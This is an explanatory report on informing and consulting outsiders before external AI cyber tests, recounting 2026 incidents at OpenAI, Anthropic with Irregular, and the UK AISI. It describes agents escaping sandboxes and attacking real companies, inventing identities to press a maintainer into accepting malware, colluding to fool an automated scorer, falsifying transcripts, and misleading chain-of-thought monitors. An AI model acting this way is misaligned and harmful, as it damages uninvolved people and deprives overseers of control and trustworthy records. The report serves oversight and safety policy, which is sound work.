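# Notice and Consultation Before Outside Tests of Capable AI Models

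## What is outside testing, and how can a test harm people who are not part of it?

Outside testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for the company or group that made it. This report calls the maker the developer and the examiner the tester, though many documents say "evaluator". Much of this work is harmless, such as putting questions to a model and marking its answers. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network has to let it try, and in the summer of 2026 several models under test reached real companies and real people who had no part in the tests. An outsider is anyone who is not a party to a test but could be affected by it. Developers, testers and governments are still working out which outsiders should hear of a test beforehand, whose opinion should count, and whose permission a tester needs.

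### Who tests, and why before release

Governments run some of the best-known testing teams. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Outside government, the nonprofit METR measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The contractor Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for the large developers.

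Academics and independent researchers often work on models already on sale, without a contract. Some rely on a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. A growing number of people can also get a model with weaker filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of such access.

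The case for letting outsiders test a model before release rests mostly on independence and timing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argues that an independent tester can check a company's safety claims without the company's conflict of interest, and that a government tester can bring knowledge of national security threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes a more modest role, in which testers confirm the developer's work, try other methods on the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. In either role, testers who find a weakness before release give the developer a chance to fix it before the public gets the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an EU code of practice and an Illinois statute both mention outside evaluation.

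### What a risky test looks like

The riskier tests usually involve an agent, a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The sandbox may contain a cyber range, which is a simulated network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one that calls for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another that calls for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a "flag", such as a string of text, in the target system, and the agent succeeds if it finds the flag. The scope of a test is the set of targets, actions and networks that it permits.

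In a hypothetical example, a nonprofit tester wants to know whether an unreleased model could steal patient records from a small clinic. The tester invents and names a clinic, builds its booking system inside a sandbox, and hides a flag in the patient database. The developer switches off the model's filters. The sandbox's only opening lets the agent visit a public code-sharing site to download tools.

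Released models come with classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block requests for things like malware. Testing with these filters on shows how well they work. To learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, a tester needs reduced safeguards, a configuration in which the filters are off. OpenAI (2026) gives this reason for lowering safeguards in some cyber tests, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the arrangement as common practice.

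Internet access is harder to justify, and testers and developers do not quite agree about it. AISI allowed it because a human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls controlled access "at times critical", since real attackers rely on the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now makes no internet access the default, with exceptions to be worked through with the tester. Testers with less money have fewer options. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) is an academic study of how agents misbehave when they hit errors. Its researchers could not afford to host a copy of the internet and did not want to fill the real one with fake profiles. They went back through their agents' outbound connections only when peer reviewers prompted them to, and found no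 unauthorised contact with third parties.

### How outsiders get hurt

The most direct harm is an attack on a real system. Suppose the made-up clinic has the same name as a real one. The agent finds the real clinic's website through the opening in the sandbox, takes it for part of the exercise and breaks in. Irregular reported this kind of accident in 2026, with a fictional company in place of the clinic. It put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, so even rare accidents will eventually happen.

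There is also reason to expect agents to stray more in cyber tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and working around obstacles. An unsolvable task makes straying more likely because the agent keeps looking for another way to complete it. Of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within the permitted scope, and for nine more the reports don't make clear whether it could. Only one of the 22 happened in deployment, but deployment incidents may be undercounted, since testers keep and read transcripts, while an agent misbehaving in an ordinary office may leave no comparable record.

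An agent can also target people. In the clinic test, it might find that the easiest way in is to write to a receptionist, posing as the software supplier. AISI saw something close to this in July 2026, when an agent invented identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the sandbox had not failed. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Still, the maintainer had to deal with the invented identities, and AISI and the code-hosting company GitHub had to clear away what the agent left behind.

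A test can also cause harm long after the agent has stopped. If the clinic test goes well, the tester has a working attack on booking software, perhaps software that real clinics use, along with the prompts that produced it. A leak of that material can harm clinics that had no part in the test, and so can a leak of the model itself. Hurel and colleagues note that in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google supported their study, and they say that some of the other threats they list are still hypothetical.

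Finally, a tester may change a model and then lose control of it. In some tests, the tester fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to see whether a safeguard survives. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly downloadable protein models was an effective safeguard, though not necessarily a durable one against fine-tuning. A tester who defeats a safeguard this way has a more dangerous model than it started with. Unlike the effect of a trick prompt, the change lasts after the session ends, and if someone steals a copy of the model, nobody can recall it. The added risk may be small for a downloadable model, since anyone could do the same retraining, but it could be large for an unreleased one. AISI raised the general worry in 2024 as a possibility, not as something that had already occurred.

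### Telling, asking and getting permission

People use words like "inform" and "consult" loosely in this area, and the differences matter a good deal to an outsider.

Notice means telling someone about a test before it runs, without needing a reply. For example, the clinic tester emails the code-sharing site on Monday to say that the test will run on Wednesday, list the addresses the traffic will come from, and give a phone number. The site can then recognise odd behaviour and knows whom to ring, but it has no say in whether the test happens.

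Consultation means asking for someone's view before the test and taking it into account, without giving them a veto. For example, a tester might show its plan to a site's security team, who ask for slower downloads and a ban on creating accounts. The tester could accept the ban, explain why it cannot accept slower downloads, and go ahead.

Authorisation is permission that the tester must have before running the test. The tester needs it from the developer, who controls the unreleased model and its filters. To attack a real clinic's live booking system, the tester would also need the clinic's authorisation, just as security firms doing ordinary penetration testing break into a client's systems only at the client's request.

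Incident notification comes after a test has gone wrong. If the agent has copied the real clinic's patient list, for example, the tester tells the clinic, the developer and the authorities what happened, and someone tells the patients.

The table lists who might be told what in the clinic test. No single law or code requires everything in it.

| Audience | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
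| Developer | Request for authorisation: model version, filters, internet access | Immediate call if the agent leaves its scope | Results, and a full account of any incident |
| Government | Notice, or consultation if the findings could affect national security | Call if the agent is attacking a live system | Incident notification; dangerous findings through a restricted channel |
| System owner | Notice to the code-sharing site; request for authorisation to any real clinic chosen as a target | Warning, and a contact who can stop the run | Incident notification, logs, help with cleaning up |
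| Affected people | Usually nothing, since nobody knows who they will be | Warning if they can still protect themselves | What the agent took or sent, and what to do about it |
| Public | Perhaps a general statement that such tests take place | Usually nothing | A report with the dangerous details left out |

The middle column is easy to neglect. Once an agent is inside a real database, the tester has little time to work out who should call the owner. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of that summer's incidents, therefore calls for a procedure, fixed in advance, for pausing the test and notifying people, with responsibilities assigned across the developer and its contractor. Notification can happen quickly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was briefed on AISI's July incident the day it was discovered.

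### Why a contract cannot consent for outsiders

The developer and the tester in the clinic test will probably have signed a contract, which can settle matters such as which filters are turned off and who pays if the model leaks. Each side can give up its own rights, but not the real clinic's right to keep strangers out of its database. Safe harbours are limited in the same way, so the clinic can still sue even if the developer has promised not to.

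American computer-crime law fits this picture fairly well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Lawfare quotes it, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case that Mondaq summarises, a company entered Facebook using passwords that Facebook users had given it. A federal appeals court held that Facebook could still shut the company out. Since the account holders' permission could not override the operator's refusal, a contract between two parties with no connection to the operator provides even less basis for access.

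A newer ruling, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, probably does not help testers. As Ropes & Gray (2026) report it, the court held on the facts before it that an AI agent helping someone around a website did not break the Act, because the user, not the tool, was accessing the site. If the person behind the agent counts as the visitor, then the tester is the visitor, and the real clinic never let the tester in. Legal liability remains unsettled when no human told the agent to break in, a question that Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise about the summer's incidents in *AI Gone Rogue*. A company might escape liability on that ground, but the clinic still would not have agreed to the access.

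Medical research has had this gap for longer. In some studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers who have given informed consent, but neighbours who might catch the disease have not consented. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that US rules set no specific limit on the risks to such bystanders and do not require their consent. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that some writers question whether ethics boards should consider third parties at all, while others argue that the duty to avoid causing harm extends to them.

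Steel thinks that asking everyone for permission cannot work, because a single refusal would stop a study and nearly every study affects someone, if only by making it harder to park nearby. Refusals can also conflict. Suppose that driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, and that staying at home slightly raises the chance of the floor giving way onto the neighbour below. If both of them refuse, the commuter has no permitted option. Steel thinks a community instead gives its permission through the laws of a legitimate state, and that researchers obtain it by obeying those laws.

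That seems right, and it means the clinic tester does not need a signature from every clinic in the country. But it does not excuse the break-in, because the law that is supposed to give the community's permission also protects the clinic's computers from unauthorised access.

The other remedy is to reduce the risk until consent hardly matters. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests that strictly isolating infected volunteers can bring the risk to third parties close to zero, which removes the need to ask for their consent but places a considerable burden on the volunteers. A sealed sandbox does the same for an AI test, if it holds, but makes the test less realistic. Once the clinic tester opens the sandbox, it has a reason to contact whoever the agent can now reach. It can email the code-sharing site beforehand because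 it chose that site, but it does not know that the real clinic exists until the agent finds it, and by then the tester can only notify the clinic of the incident.

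## What happened when tests reached real people and companies in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had taken action against outsiders. None reported warning those outsiders in advance. Two could hardly have done so, because they thought their test environments were cut off from the internet. The cases differ mainly in how the harm was discovered and how long those affected waited to hear about it.

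### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first disclosure concerned an internal test at OpenAI, during which agents running on two of the company's models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release.

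The case still matters for outside testing, because Hugging Face would have been no better off if a contractor had been running the benchmark. Unlike outside testers, OpenAI employed everyone who ran the test, watched the network and controlled the models, so nobody had to contact another company before acting. Even so, agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days before OpenAI began shutting the tests down. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

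- 26 May: During training, agents get onto the internet through an internal store from which they install software. An internal team notices some of this at around the same time.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: The agents' traffic has knocked the software store offline. Responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down.
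- 6 July: OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cyber tests.
- 8 July: Agents reach the public internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's own data.
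- 19 July: A new alert goes off at OpenAI. About five and a half hours later, responders begin stopping the runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI works out that its agents were probably the intruders and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

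Hugging Face detected the harm itself and had to respond without knowing who had caused it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines. They also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. If OpenAI had called on 13 July, the staff would have avoided some of this work and would at least have known whom to ask for logs. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report in July with contributions from OpenAI, whose own full account was still weeks away.

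Other outsiders waited longer to be notified. The agents had used leaked passwords or similar credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was still finding such cases and notifying the services' owners. It had seen no evidence of wider damage to the services.

OpenAI had no agreement with Hugging Face about the test and believed it did not need one, because the test environment was supposed to be isolated. By 5 July, that isolation had already failed once. OpenAI then repaired the flaw it knew about, removed a shared credential and resumed testing. Within a day, the agents had found another way out. The decision to resume looks worse than the decision on 27 June, when responders had less information. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incident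 response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

On 27 June there was no intrusion at Hugging Face to report, so OpenAI can't fairly be accused of withholding news of one for three weeks. Its failure then was in not stopping the run. Senator Josh Hawley objected to the same failure when he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", in a letter quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI did tell JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software within about a day of the discovery, as the security industry has long expected of people who find flaws. It had no comparable routine for warning a company that its agents might reach next. An episode in May had hinted that this company would be Hugging Face. Agents doing unrelated work had used leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and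 the July intrusion.

### What METR found at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside investigators to the company during its own inquiry. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the fullest independent account of what the agents were doing.

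OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The people who wrote the benchmark had not realised that the weakness the agents were told to exploit could not be exploited.

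OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR came to think that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

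METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents had also researched ways to falsify their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. Even this low rate matters for incident notification, because testers normally start with the transcripts when they want to tell a victim what was taken.

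OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

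Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), relying on reporting by The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He is roughly right about the data, since nearly all the transcripts METR read came from 7 July or later. But the investigators had originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

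METR looked at how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. This is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know who should have told whom. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June and why nobody connected the two incidents before 20 July.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents across six runs, all in test environments built by Irregular. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday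 27 July, and published its findings on Thursday 30 July.

Anthropic and Irregular had agreed on more beforehand than the parties in the OpenAI case, but they got a crucial setting wrong: internet access. Irregular supplied the environment and the fictional scenarios. The Claude models ran without their usual filters, and the prompt described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, without explaining who misunderstood what, and says neither company knew until the review. Checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem. Either company could also have read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

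Irregular also assumed that the name of the fictional company in one scenario did not correspond to any real entity. The name matched a real domain, which Irregular blames on human oversight. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

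The other two incidents did not begin with a coincidence of names. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic counted the company among the three affected organisations and told the registry's team what had happened. In July, Anthropic did not say whether it had also contacted the owners of the other 14 systems. In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

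Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell the victims after identifying the incidents. That was fairly quick, although a company whose passwords had leaked might have wanted to hear sooner. The delay before anyone looked for the incidents was much longer. The earliest dated from April, so at least one organisation had gone about three months without knowing. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves, and learned of the incidents only because someone else had read old transcripts. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Hugging Face, by contrast, had discovered its own break-in.

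Irregular also had to notify its other clients. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online from Irregular's environment. In one test, the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. According to Semafor, Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The matching name probably came from the same scenario each time. If so, models from more than one developer attacked the same real company, and only Irregular was in a position to know about all of the attacks. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a sandbox escape, and it has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

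While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, been unable to, and gone on to break into third parties' systems. The people affected had waited at least six months for notice. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cyber tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

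Anthropic says its first search was imperfect partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was probably the right choice, since three organisations heard weeks earlier than they would have if Anthropic had waited for a complete search. But the victims of the January incident bore the consequences of the quick search and had no say in it. Anthropic found the missing runs while preparing material for an outside investigator. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

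### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, while the other two incidents were still unfolding. The actions began four days after OpenAI's public warning. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, but an Anthropic model caused most of the problems at AISI, which began two days later. Neither organisation said in its first public account whether AISI knew about the pause. Anthropic had not yet announced its findings, but privately warning the other people testing its models might have made a difference.

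AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, whereas at Irregular it had been left on by mistake. As a trusted partner of the developers, AISI had also switched off their cyber filters. Its account describes no arrangement with GitHub, where most of the incident took place.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It later counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, so the number of runs does not fully explain the difference. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long line of activity by one agent, the one that invented people to vouch for its malicious code, so they were not 19 separate incidents. That agent also wrote directly to real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK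 cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. An agent also left messages and working accounts on GitHub, which later agents found and used.

Outsiders were apparently the first to notice. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows a member of the public warning, while the agent was still working, that the proposed code contained malware. The agent denied it, and a second invented person supported the denial. Because the accounts used made-up names, people on the project had no obvious way to know that a British government body was running the agent or whom to contact to stop it.

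On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had to its own first alerts, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

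The government's cyber security centre heard the same day. GitHub heard within a week of the discovery, before AISI published its account on 4 August, but AISI does not give the date. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. GitHub and AISI then contacted the users the agent had interacted with, and AISI contacted other affected parties. A maintainer who had spent part of a weekend arguing with invented people might therefore have waited more than a week to learn that they were not real.

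AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task look unsolvable within its proper limits. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems but did little to protect anyone on the open internet. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

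AISI knows of no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, narrowly prevented it. One of them, the member of the public, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

### Was it the tests or the models?

People who have studied these incidents disagree about how much to blame the test design and how much to blame misalignment, a model's tendency to behave in ways its developer did not intend.

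Willison makes the clearest case that the testers were at fault. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had disabled the filters and left the agents free to use the internet. He had already called this kind of testing "a spectacularly risky business" after the Anthropic disclosure. The testers' own admissions, including those about Irregular's unlucky name and AISI's faulty prompts, support his case. Representative Greg Casar drew a similar conclusion about OpenAI after reading its answers to his questions, which he thought revealed improper sandboxing and flawed security practice. Anthropic's first account also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

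In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes from AISI's published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. This fits AISI's case fairly well, since AISI had not forbidden the agents to deceive real people. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents offline, and METR found that some agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway.

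AISI's faulty prompts don't explain every case either, because in some runs the agent strayed even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

The best evidence for misalignment comes from Anthropic, which changed its mind. In July it argued that Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its main evidence was that Claude kept saying so in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Anthropic now thinks those statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

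To test the earlier explanation, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed some of the evidence to see whether the models behaved differently. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw only individual pieces of output from the incident, without what had come before, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about harm and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

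The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The internal research model had seemed to be the good example in July because it stopped of its own accord. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. That weakens one of the reasons Anthropic had given for cautious optimism.

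Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. These rates are hard to apply to the real world. In a related simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

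There is some reason to trust Anthropic's revised assessment of its own models, because the revision went against the company's interests. It would have been more comfortable to keep blaming a setting in a contractor's environment. METR has also agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that the models behaved badly once they got out. For the outside company, isolation matters most, because it keeps even a reckless model from reaching the company's systems.

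If a test has any opening to the internet, a prompt setting out which systems are in scope may not reliably keep the model offline. Anthropic suggested in July that such a prompt would probably have worked for Claude, but the later experiments had mixed results. Clues about authorisation made a large difference to Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 continued despite most of the hints that its targets were real. Testers also can't rely on the model's own reasoning to reveal the problem. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitors too.

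The table compares the three cases. It shows the delay from the first harm, which is what matters to a victim, and the delay from discovery, which a tester or developer can most easily control.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | Internal, on OpenAI's own models | Anthropic's models in an environment built by Irregular | Government test of several developers' models |
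| Settled beforehand | OpenAI's internal controls only | Filters off; internet supposedly off | Filters off; internet on by AISI's choice |
| Assumption that failed | The environment was sealed, and repairing one flaw made it safe to resume | The internet was off, and no real company had the fictional name | Agents would use the internet for tools, not against people |
| When agents reached outsiders | Hugging Face's live systems, 11 to 13 July | From April; a fourth case in January | 25 to 28 July |
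| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, reading old transcripts | Apparently a member of the public, then AISI's security team |
| When the victims heard | 20 July | From 27 July; the fourth case in August or later | GitHub between 28 July and 4 August |
| Delay from first harm | 9 days | About three months for the earliest of the first three; at least six months for the fourth | At most 10 days for GitHub |
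| Delay from discovery | 1 day after the alert of 19 July | 3 days for the first three | At most 7 days for GitHub |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; the fourth case later | 4 August |

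## What should a tester settle with the model's developer first?

Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test machines were offline, and a written agreement that someone had checked against the machines might have caught the mistake. Any tester that wants an unreleased model, or a released one with its filters off, has to go to the developer, so the two can settle details like network access before the first run. A researcher who tests a public product from an ordinary account can start without telling anyone, and may have good reasons to.

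### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published a set of practices for outside partners. It had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of those models after the July incidents and resumed them with the practices in place. It says it also follows the practices internally.

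These practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandbox, agent or harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Customers using a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5, are exempt. Partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, were still waiting for companion practices in August. So a partner's duties depend on whether the safeguards are on, not on how dangerous the task is. A university group that tricks Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards and connects the resulting agent to the internet has no duties under these practices, though it may well be breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

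The sandbox is offline by default except for one connection to the model's API, which the tester's software uses to send text to the model and receive its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, where an agent can't get them. The tester has to verify all this before every evaluation.

If a tester needs internet access, the tester and Anthropic consider case by case whether they could reliably detect and halt a run in which the model acts outside its declared scope. Anthropic describes this as working with the evaluator, but it can decline to supply the model, so in practice the tester needs its authorisation rather than just consultation. AISI's July test had no live monitoring of this kind and would probably not have been authorised.

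Before a run, the tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants partners to do this at length, since they may go on to run an evaluation thousands of times. In the clinic test, the agent would spend days trying to break out of the sandbox before it got access to the booking system.

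A clean result from this exercise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have failed to find a way out, or found one and not reported it. The second possibility is plausible, given that some of OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. The exercise is still worth doing because the tester can close any hole the model does report.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that the task can be solved. That check might have prevented some of the trouble at OpenAI and AISI. It won't work for every test, though, because a tester who wants to see whether a model can find an undiscovered flaw can't know that one exists. A reasonable substitute is to let the agent give up, which the model in Anthropic's January incident tried to do but couldn't.

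Every prompt must set out the scope, and Anthropic wants partners to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The wording matters most when the sandbox is misconfigured. An agent that has been told it has no internet access and then reaches a live website has a reason to treat the website as simulated. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies however the sandbox is set up.

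While the test runs, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, its actions and its network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules. Fixed rules about network traffic look more dependable for protecting outsiders, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors. A rule that ends the run whenever the agent contacts an unlisted address works regardless of how the agent interprets its surroundings.

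These practices are mostly about containing the agent. Anthropic does not specify how quickly a partner must report a breach, who can stop a run at the weekend, or whether Anthropic or the partner should call the owner of a system the agent has reached. A tester should get these answers in writing, with names and phone numbers.

The duties are also one-sided, since nothing in the August practices commits Anthropic to warning its partners if it halts its own tests over a model's behaviour, as it did in July. Anthropic should make that commitment. A developer is often the only party that knows everyone testing a given model, and it can tell them all that the model has misbehaved and what to check for, without saying whose test it was.

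### Access, time and the right to publish

The tester and the developer also have to agree on what the tester may examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions and reads its answers. With white-box access, the tester can study the model's internal workings and retrain it. Grey-box access falls in between. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes a leak more damaging. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and written rules of engagement.

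Testers often get very little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is hardly enough for the evaluation, let alone the long escape exercise that Anthropic now wants beforehand. A developer that asks for more careful preparation has to supply the model earlier, or the tester will skimp on either the preparation or the evaluation.

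Even a long testing period before release may start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, who come from outside organisations but work inside the developer and see models during training. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of this in the autumn of 2026, on rather different terms.

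Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.

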